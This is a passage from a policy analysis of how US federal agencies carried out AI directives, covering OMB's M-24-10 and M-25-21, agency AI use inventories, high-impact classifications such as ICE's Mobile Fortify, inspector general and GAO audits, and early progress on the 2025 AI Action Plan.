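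The National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers access to computing power, data and models from agencies and companies. It supported 35 projects in May 2024. Axios (2024) reported that it supported more than 80 research teams by July, and the number passed 150 by October. The pilot continued after the order ended, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended establishing it for the long term.

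The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help carry out NIST's tasks under Biden's order. The order did not call for the institute, so it appears in the tracker only as evidence for other requirements and does not count separately in any completion rate. By October 2024, the institute had agreements with two leading developers and had begun testing major models before their release. Commerce kept it after the order was revoked, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and revised its mission.

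In July 2024 NIST published frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI. They were voluntary for companies, so they had no legal force to lose when the order was revoked. The government can still change NIST's main AI risk framework, which they build on. The 2025 plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework.

The White House counted more than 250 hires in the order's AI hiring drive by October 2024. Homeland Security had hired just over 30 of the 50 people it planned for its own AI corps. On the day Trump revoked the order, he turned the US Digital Service, one of the drive's main recruiters, into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting campaign. *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order* (Werner, 2024), as updated in February 2026, lists federal AI hiring programs among those that have been "paused,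 restructured, or rescinded entirely", but does not specify which happened to which program. The White House's total counts hires, so it would not have fallen even if all of them had left. The number still in government a year or two later would be a better measure of the drive's lasting effect.

A completion rate keeps some of its value when a later president cancels the results, because it measures whether agencies can do what a president tells them to do by a given date. The revocation does not change what they completed in 2024. But the rate is a poor guide to how much of a policy remains. To measure that, a tracker would also have to record when each output ended. If agencies complete 80 of 100 requirements and 30 of the 80 outputs are gone two years later, the completion rate is still 80%. The survival rate is 50/80, or about 63%, and only half of what the directive called for is still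 in place.

Survival matters more for some outputs than for others. A report may have served its purpose once officials have read it and made a decision, even if a later government withdraws it, but a reporting duty is useful only while companies are reporting. Five prominent cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the output that disappeared most completely was the only one that placed a legal duty on companies, and that duty depended on the order. It was arguably also the most important of the five for overseeing advanced AI, and it lasted about a year. A final rule would probably have been harder to remove, because agencies normally have to give notice and take public comments before repealing one.

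## Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

The rules on agencies' own use of AI outlasted Biden's order because they also rested on statutes and on Trump's 2020 order. Soon after the revocation, Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still had to publish its list of AI uses and that OMB's 2024 memorandum remained in place. OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept most of its structure. Both administrations have required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a compliance plan, list their AI uses every year, and apply minimum safeguards to the riskiest ones. Large agencies have mostly done the first three, but there is much less public evidence that they have applied the safeguards.

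### What changed between the memoranda

OMB's earlier memo, M-24-10 (*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, March 2024), set stricter rules for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. M-25-21 merged these two categories into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

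| | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required | Required within 60 days |
| Compliance plan | Required | Required within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 |
| List of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Test for those uses | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision or action |
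| Safeguards due | December 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Agencies got another 16 months to put safeguards in place, and the new test probably covers fewer systems. Suppose software ranks visa files by fraud risk, and an officer reads the riskiest ones and decides. The ranking significantly influences who gets a closer look, but the agency could argue that the officer's reading is the principal basis for each decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, objects to the test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision at all.

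The Office of Management and Budget presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and ruling on applications for federal benefits. The examples no longer mention election integrity or imitating someone's voice or likeness without consent, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. An official can set the presumption aside by explaining in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision and the reason for it.

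Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, the agency must also take feedback from the public and let people appeal decisions that harm them. If a system does not meet these standards, the agency must safely stop using it.

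There are two exceptions to this. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

### Officers and plans

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) checked the first two duties under M-24-10, using public information up to October 20, 2024. Of 35 large agencies, 94% had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with 30% of all 266 agencies in the study.

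Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. M-25-21 still allows agencies to appoint officials who have other jobs, provided they have significant expertise in AI. About 65% of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets, though the researchers note that the uncertain budget outlook may have contributed. Those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office. The main exception was the Department of Defense, with a proposed $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

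Agencies complied better with the deadline for compliance plans than with the earlier orders. By the deadline, 22 of the 35 large agencies (63%) had posted a plan or a statement that they used no AI, and within several weeks 30 (86%) had. Stanford HAI contrasts the 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published plans for regulating AI by 2022. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier count included many small regulators and the later one only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies, 55 (21%) had posted a plan or statement. But all 24 of the major agencies required by law to have a chief financial officer had done so, which is a clear improvement on the earlier record.

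The researchers then read the 42 documents that were actual plans.

| What the plan contained | Agencies | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of an internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use | 28 | 67% |
| Work on internal guidance for generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| Details of how those safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

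The last three rows show most clearly that the result depends on how much detail the question asks for. Most of the plans say the agency is developing guidance on generative AI, but only 21% explain how the safeguards work. These figures measure only what agencies wrote down.

M-25-21 gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to write a policy on generative AI with adequate safeguards. The main text says agencies "should" do this, but the table at the end lists it as a required action, so anyone tracking compliance would have to decide whether it counts as a requirement.

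### What the inventories count

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 (12%) are high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory covers 41 agencies and that uses rose 69% from 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same total but reports 56 agencies and a 105% rise. The growth rates differ because Brookings uses a 2024 total of 2,133, while Government Executive uses 1,757, which is probably an earlier tally.

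Neither rate is a good measure of how fast agencies are adopting AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used. Without NASA, the 69% rate falls to about 51%. The total also includes plans, pilots and retired systems. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses with a reported status were not yet in full operation.

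The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national-security uses and most research, all of which are still exempt. It does not cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, has used inside agencies. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Department of Justice acknowledged withholding some information under existing restrictions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies put common commercial products in a separate, consolidated report, on the grounds that listing every instance is impracticable. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so some of the most widespread uses may not be among the 3,611.

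Much of the delay in publishing came from a 43-day government shutdown, after which OMB moved the deadline for agencies to post their lists from December 2, 2025, to January 28, 2026. EPA first posted its list on February 10, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). That was 13 days after the revised deadline and 70 days after the original. OMB had published its reporting guidance in earlier years but not this time, and outsiders can't tell whether an agency is late without knowing the deadline. FedScoop had to obtain a copy of the guidance to learn the dates.

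Agencies have been slow to correct errors in their AI inventories. GAO reported that by July 2025 they had implemented only four of the 35 recommendations from its 2023 audit, so at least 11 of the 15 that called for a corrected inventory remained open. Some agencies still list the same tool several times with different risk ratings.

Agencies also interpret "high-impact" differently, even within one department. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marks a use as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" when the AI output is not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also part of DHS, has marked uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for a decision. Among the uses that Brookings could match between years, agencies had flagged roughly 200 as risky in 2024. Of these, 85% kept a high-impact label and 32 lost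 it. Only eight other uses gained the label.

DHS sets the presumption aside unusually often. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 were 47% of the total, compared with about 14% across all other agencies, although the two counts may differ slightly in which uses they include. One of the 46 was Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only standardized address data, which is not a principal basis for any decision.

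### One entry, from duty to public record

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Under M-25-21, biometric identification in law enforcement is presumed to be high-impact, so ICE had to list the app, classify it and report on its safeguards. The table draws on the January 2026 entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*.

| What ICE published | What an outsider can verify |
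|---|---|
| In use since May 20, 2025 | Fits press reports from June 2025 |
| High-impact | Matches the presumption in M-25-21 |
| Matching technology from the company NEC, through CBP | The vendor's name, but not how well the technology works |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeals all "in-progress" | That ICE did not claim to have finished, but not how far it had got |
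| Potential impacts to follow from the assessment | Nothing yet |

The entry was the first official confirmation that NEC supplied the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE's statement that the safeguards were unfinished is fairly credible, because an agency has little reason to understate its own compliance.

But the public had learned of the app from the news site 404 Media, which reported on it in June 2025, drawing on a leaked email that told officers to use it on people they could not identify (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, 2025). DHS updated its inventory the following month without listing the app.

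The entry does not include an error rate, the number of scans, or what happens when the app wrongly matches someone. ICE says it did not test the underlying models and refers readers to CBP's entry. The answer under "operator training" is about monitoring protocols and seems to come from the field above it, so the public cannot tell whether ICE had trained its officers.

It is less clear whether ICE had broken the rules by January. M-25-21 calls for testing and an impact assessment before deployment. ICE deployed the app about seven weeks after OMB issued the memorandum, evidently before assessing it. But agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document their safeguards, so ICE had not yet missed that deadline.

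GAO reviewed the January inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards for transparency. The two findings are easier to reconcile if GAO was checking whether each field had an answer, because an entry of "in-progress" would count as one.

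### The April 2026 deadline

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to have safeguards in place for every high-impact AI system or stop using it. M-25-21 allows waivers but has no procedure for extensions. Around the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives results for about half of them.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
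|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance; completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
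| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| EPA | Relabeled one use; its only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Reported no shutdowns for non-compliance; its inventory did not give risk levels |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No public update |

Three agencies therefore claimed to comply, but NASA's own inventory contradicted its claim. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to fix. These results are too incomplete to calculate a government-wide compliance rate. As a rough baseline, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure includes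 many entries that agencies wrote before the deadline, and missing information does not prove that the safeguard itself was missing.

Agencies could raise their compliance rates without adding any safeguards by relabeling systems as not high-impact. Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact systems and six meet the standards, a compliance rate of 60%. If it relabels the other four, the rate becomes 100%, even though the agency still runs all ten systems in the same way. Some relabeling is reasonable. The Department of Energy's two relabeled uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that would rarely be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Alongside the compliance rate, a tracker should therefore count how many uses lose the label and check the reasons.

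Waivers were rare. The only one that FedScoop describes is for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. The National Archives says it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Agencies may have needed few waivers, but relabeling a system is also less work than getting a waiver. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must assess the risks of the specific system, report to OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. An agency that relabels a system must document its reasoning and publish a summary, but OMB sees the full determination only if it asks.

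DHS did not update its inventory until July, more than three months late. It had generally filled in the missing safeguard information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several unexplained changes:

- CBP removed the high-impact label from a tool that checks travelers' identities, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. It gave no reason, although M-25-21 requires a public justification for such determinations.
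- ICE moved a license-plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Its safeguard fields had all read "in-progress", and ICE deleted those too.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

Other changes were more encouraging. The Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The deadline may have prompted the retirement, but DHS did not explain the decision.

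From April to July, the public could not tell whether DHS was complying. ICE was still using Mobile Fortify, so either it had put the safeguards in place without saying so, it had an unpublished waiver or exemption, or it was breaking the rules. DHS had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its April report, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected that as an excuse because agencies knew the deadline was coming. They had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

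### Overlapping duties

M-25-21 is one of many texts agencies must follow. As of July 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Ten oversight and advisory groups also had a role. The number of requirements has probably grown since, because OMB issued M-26-04 in December 2025, with new rules on transparency and political neutrality for the language models that agencies buy. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, warn that building oversight while speeding up adoption can slow agencies down and create uncertainty for them and their vendors.

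But the total of 94 requirements is a poor measure of the burden on any one agency. Many of them fall on a single body, such as OMB or the Department of Commerce, and others overlap so closely that one document can satisfy several. For example, the 2020 order, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and M-25-21 all require an inventory, and agencies publish one list to meet all three requirements. The table of actions in M-25-21 has 11 items, ten of which apply to a large civilian agency. For one of those ten, applying the safeguards, Veterans Affairs had to complete nine fields for each of 90 systems, or 810 fields in all.

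This detailed work is most burdensome for officials who already have another job and no dedicated budget. Shortages of resources and expertise were among the most common barriers in the 2024 compliance plans. The supply of new specialists has also shrunk. In its April 2026 report, Brookings found only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise.

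Overlap also has an advantage, because it kept the requirement to inventory AI uses in force when Biden's order ended. Removing duplicates would make the rules easier to follow but also easier to cancel. A central website would help without changing any duties. AI.gov used to list each agency's chief AI officer, compliance plan and AI uses, but the administration now uses it for speeches, fact sheets and executive actions. Brookings recommends restoring the listings, which would add little to agencies' work because they already have to publish most of this material on their own sites.

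## Inspectors general and other audits inside agencies

Auditors with access to internal records can check whether staff follow the safeguards an agency reports in its inventory, which outsiders can rarely do. Between November 2024 and June 2026, inspectors general published audits of whether the Department of Defense, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) followed specific AI directives. GAO also audited how agencies buy AI.

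### How auditors build a finding

Auditors compare what they find with what a rule requires, explain the cause and consequence of any gap, and recommend a remedy. The agency normally sees a draft and replies in writing, and the auditors print its reply in the final report.

*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024), by the Defense Department's office of inspector general, describes a February 2022 order from the deputy secretary of defense for officials to write a charter for the department's new AI office.

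| Part of the finding | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|
| Rule | Issue the charter by June 1, 2022 |
| Condition | Still a draft in June 2024, two years after the deadline |
| Cause | Officials cited the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies |
| Consequence | Confusion about what the AI office was responsible for |
| Recommendation | Review older guidance, then approve the charter and a more detailed instruction |
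| Reply | Neither agreed nor disagreed, but said the instruction was on its way |

A tracker might have shown that the charter was late, but it could not have shown why or that the delay confused officials, because the auditors learned both from interviews. The explanation for the delay is the weakest part of this finding, since it rests on the word of the officials responsible for the delay.

Auditors can also check directly what agencies do. GAO used 11 recommended practices to assess a Homeland Security tool that detects personal information, and found that the department had fully implemented four of them. Other auditors have searched a database of medical errors and measured how long AI systems waited for approval.

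The auditors had wanted the Defense Department to settle the AI office's role. The department later published the charter, according to Federal News Network. But nine months after the audit, the office's role changed again when the deputy secretary moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains.

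### Requirements that depend on another agency

A December 2022 defense law required the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and their inspectors general to audit the results. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the FBI and a small intelligence office in the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the two parts of the department that belong to the intelligence community.

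The auditors scored both on 15 provisions. Ten of these had to wait for action by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

| | Met, out of all 15 | Met, out of the five not waiting on ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 3 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| DEA intelligence office | 4 (27%) | 4 (80%) |

The lower rates are better for judging how much of the law the government had carried out, and the higher ones are better for judging the two agencies. Inaction by one office accounts for most of the unmet requirements, as with OMB's late guidance on the earlier orders. The auditors did not evaluate ODNI's compliance, but staff of the intelligence community's inspector general confirmed that ODNI had not acted.

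Some of the successes were slight. The DEA office was not developing any AI, so it submitted no projects to a pilot program, but it still got credit for taking part. It met another requirement, to delegate a contracting power, only in November 2024, as a result of the audit.

Both agencies also had to send Congress a report on their AI work by June 21, 2023. Neither had done so by September 2024, 15 months after the deadline. The FBI blamed management changes, work on its computer systems, and the need to adapt to Biden's AI order.

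The audit's most useful numbers concern the FBI's AI Ethics Council, which must review AI systems once they leave research and development and enter the planning stage. From January 2022 to July 2024 it approved 20 uses, after an average wait of 40 days. Another 17 were still waiting, and had been in the queue for an average of 173 days. The average wait for all 37 was therefore already about 101 days:

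(20 × 40 + 17 × 173) / 37 ≈ 101

The auditors expected the backlog of reviews to keep growing until the council cleared it. The FBI had paused all but urgent reviews in 2024 while it adapted to new directives meant to improve oversight, including OMB's M-24-10. Its workload has probably increased since. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that the bureau listed 50 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, more than double its previous number.

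### The tax agency's changing list

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) tested, among other things, whether the agency kept the inventory of AI uses that Trump's 2020 order required.

In July 2023 the IRS gave the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) a list of 33 AI projects. TIGTA decided that 16 of these, or 48%, were not AI. In February 2024 the IRS supplied a new list of 68 projects, 30 in use and 38 in development. TIGTA concluded that it could not independently establish what belonged in the inventory.

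The auditors attributed the inconsistency to changing guidance and the agency's attempts to interpret it. For example, M-24-10 excluded software that merely automates repetitive tasks, which the IRS had used for years. This explanation supports Lawrence and colleagues' view that vague definitions contribute to poor compliance.

The auditors recommended that the IRS speed up the setup of its new system for governing AI. They also recommended that it search network logs for employees' visits to outside generative AI sites and block further access, to keep employees from disclosing confidential information. They did not recommend correcting the list. The IRS agreed to both recommendations, but TIGTA still listed them as open in November 2025, a year after the audit.

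GAO returned to the same subject in March 2026. As of June 2025, the IRS inventory contained 126 active uses, of which 65 (52%) were missing from the public version because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. A tracker relying on public information would have missed more than half. GAO recommended that the IRS give more complete instructions for compiling the inventory and tell staff more clearly that it must include contractors' systems and sensitive law enforcement tools. The IRS agreed and was due to report on its progress in fall 2026.

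### Chat tools in veterans' health care

The VA audit is the most direct test of M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI. In January 2026 the department's inspector general (VA OIG) published *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an early warning about a possible risk to patients. It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

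VA provides two general chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that staff may use with patients' information. The department had not classed either tool as high-impact, so it did not have to apply the safeguards to either one. It did apply them to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes for the patient's record.

The auditors found that staff were using the chat tools for similar work. Employees had shared 135 prompts, or written instructions for the tools, on an internal app. The auditors classed 79 of these (59%) as clinical:

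- 56 were for writing clinical notes.
- 17 were for summarizing information.
- 6 had other purposes.

These prompts show that some staff were using the tools in ways the department's classification had not taken into account. Because employees chose to share them, 59% is not an estimate of how much of the tools' use is clinical, which VA had no way to measure.

VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may end up in a patient's record. VA could still argue that a draft is not "a principal basis" for treatment if a clinician reviews it, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with VA's decision to classify the Scribe as high-impact.

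M-25-21 classifies uses of AI, so the same software can be high-impact in one use but not in another. The auditors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and concluded that this use was not high-impact.

The auditors did not show that the chat tools had harmed anyone, but VA had little ability to detect such harm. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The auditors searched the reports and found no mention of AI, but the system had no category for AI, and VA could not identify which records had been written with it. The absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence that the tools are safe. The auditors also cited an outside study, which did not test VA's tools, in which an AI tool for medical notes had a fabrication rate of 1.5%. Of those fabrications, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment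 if nobody corrected them.

M-25-21, which set the rule, may also have contributed to the problem. It tells agencies to manage the risks of AI, but also to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One VA leader understood the guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." VA OIG accepted that this was consistent with part of the memorandum, but thought it had led to too little protection for clinical use.

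VA apparently did not include the chat tools among the high-impact uses for which it reported compliance in April 2026. An agency can therefore report 100% compliance for high-impact systems while leaving out a risky use that it never labeled as high-impact.

The auditors recommended that VA define the permitted clinical uses of the tools, evaluate whether they need the Scribe's safeguards, and include AI in its monitoring of patient safety. VA agreed to the last two and agreed "in principle" to the first. The target for all three is April 2027, a year after the government-wide deadline for safeguards.

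### Lessons from buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so their ability to write and supervise contracts affects how well they can control it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines this at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors studied 13 purchases in depth, including 44 contracts and other agreements.

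Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, says agencies should use an online repository built by GSA to share what they learn. None of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, and officials said their own policies did not require it.

The audit gives some examples of what agencies could lose:

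- VA retired a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials did not write down the lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a system for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell different types of homes apart. It told the vendor but kept no record for other users of the contract. Homeland Security said in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the system.
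- Managers of Maven, a military program that uses AI to identify possible targets in images, found that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They wrote stricter requirements into later contracts, which other buyers could copy.

Whether the agencies had broken a rule is less clear. M-25-22 says they "should" share knowledge, and GAO treats collecting lessons as a necessary first step toward that. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to align their policies with the memorandum, but officials confirmed the gap only for policies in effect in September. Homeland Security later promised to fix its guidance by July 2026, which suggests its policy still had the gap after the deadline.

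The audit also offers evidence about state capacity. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. At VA, a shortage of expertise made it hard to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Better record-keeping would let agencies share some of this knowledge, but they would still need people to understand the contracts and test the systems.

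### What it means to close a recommendation

Auditors track each recommendation until they close it, normally after the agency provides evidence that it has acted. The closure rate is the share of recommendations they have closed. It is an attractive measure of implementation because the auditors, not the agency, usually decide whether the evidence is good enough.

| Audit | Recommendations | Latest known status |
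|---|---|---|
| Defense, November 2024 | 2 | One closed at publication; the other then open |
| IRS, November 2024 | 2 | Both open in November 2025 |
| Justice, December 2024 | 5 | All accepted but still open at publication |
| GAO on AI purchases, April 2026 | 4 | All open in July 2026 |
| VA, June 2026 | 3 | All open in July 2026 |

Only one of these 16 recommendations is listed as closed, but treating that as a closure rate would be misleading because some of the statuses date from the day of publication and others from a year later. A fair comparison would use the same interval for every audit, for example by measuring the share of recommendations closed within 12 months.

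The terms can also mislead, because inspectors general often call a recommendation "resolved" once the agency has agreed to act or proposed a suitable remedy. DOJ OIG listed all five of its recommendations as resolved, although the agencies had not finished any of them. Homeland Security likewise accepted all of an audit's recommendations that its divisions identify, assess and track their AI uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). More than a year later, the department's inventory still contained unexplained changes.

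A bigger weakness is that an agency can often close a recommendation by producing a document. The Defense Department's AI office closed one by giving the auditors an overdue plan for carrying out its AI strategy. Closing it was reasonable because the problem was the missing plan, but the closure does not show that anyone followed the plan. GAO asked the four agencies to change their purchasing policies, so they may be able to close those recommendations before any buyer has learned anything from the repository. VA has to evaluate whether its chat tools need more safeguards, and it could presumably comply by concluding that they do not.

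Some closed recommendations never lead to action. VA OIG has separate labels for "Closed-Implemented" and "Closed-Not Implemented". DHS OIG (2020) explained that it could close recommendations after verifying the work, but also at the department's request or because of special circumstances. Even when a recommendation is labeled "implemented", outsiders can learn little from the label about the evidence behind it. For example, State Department OIG uses that label for a recommendation that the refugee bureau develop and implement oversight of AI used to review reports on its awards, but outsiders can't tell from the label how well that oversight works.

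Suppose auditors make ten recommendations and close eight. They close five after receiving a new policy, two after confirming that staff have changed how they work, and one at the agency's request, though the agency has taken no action. The closure rate is 80% and the implementation rate is 70%, but the auditors have evidence of changed practice for only 20%.

Repeating the audit is a better test than counting closed recommendations. The IRS could eventually close GAO's recommendations by issuing new instructions, but auditors would have to check again to see whether those instructions had produced a complete list.

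### Limits of audits

Directives can change while an audit is under way. GAO's review of purchases took 18 months, and the VA review took eight months, including a pause during the government shutdown. The Interior Department's inspector general reviewed AI policies as they stood in October 2024. By the time its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025) came out, a new president had rescinded most of the requirements, and the office published a short overview. Early warnings can help, as when VA's AI leaders began working with its patient safety center after the January memorandum, five months before the full report.

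An agency's own delays can also limit what auditors examine. DOJ OIG could not fully assess the FBI's AI policy because the bureau had not yet finished it. DoD OIG planned to examine how the Defense Department's AI office acquires and develops AI, but dropped that part to focus on the overdue policies. It said only that it would consider a later evaluation.

Auditors choose which cases to examine, so their findings do not show how common a problem is. GAO warns that the 13 purchases it reviewed do not represent AI purchases in general. The auditors chose four Defense Department cases with the help of a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. That selection is harder to judge because readers of the public report cannot compare the four with the rest of the list.

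The risk of removal also gives inspectors general a reason to avoid politically awkward subjects, and outsiders cannot see which audits an office decided against. Congress can reduce this problem by requiring particular audits, as it did in the 2022 intelligence provisions, which led to DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024). When a statute specifies the subject and deadline, an office has less freedom to avoid the subject, and outsiders can tell if the audit never appears.

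## Trump's AI Action Plan and the order against state AI laws

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes about a hundred recommendations, most of them without deadlines, so few can be late. The order against state AI laws, which President Trump signed in December 2025, has seven main duties and sets fixed deadlines for four of them. Three of those deadlines fell on the same day, and agencies missed all three.

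### Counting the plan's recommendations

The January 2025 order reprinted by CustomsMobile gave officials 180 days to submit the plan to the president, which made it due on July 22. Trump presented it at a summit the next day, so the officials probably met the deadline.

The White House announced "over 90" policy actions. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts 103 recommendations. The two figures are compatible, but the gap probably also reflects different ways of dividing the text. For example, the plan called for giving researchers more access to computing power and for improving the financial market for computing power, which one reader might count as one recommendation and another as two.

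The Wilson Center looked for public evidence on each recommendation up to August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The review's main finding is that a majority of the recommendations have made progress, even by a strict standard that requires public verification. That majority depends on counting partial implementation, which gives 61 of 103 recommendations (59%), or 70 (68%) with work in progress included. Only 7 (7%) were verified as complete. If the review rated those 70 correctly, the true completion rate was between 7%, if none of the remaining 33 were complete, and 39% (40 of 103), if all of them were.

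These rates are not comparable with Stanford HAI's 71% for Biden's order. Stanford HAI counted only requirements that had come due, and most of the plan's recommendations have no deadline. An agency that has done half the work on one of them after a year may be slow, or may be moving as fast as the White House expected.

### What "progress" covers

Most of the evidence of progress consists of guidance, requests for information, calls for grant applications, task forces and similar steps. The Wilson Center found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, brought infrastructure into use or improved their purchasing. Some of the work began before the plan. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible data center sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

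The review describes some recommendations in enough detail to score them again. In the table below, "announced" means the government has proposed the action but there is no public sign of it. "Under way" means agencies have taken steps, and "delivered" means the thing exists and people can use it.

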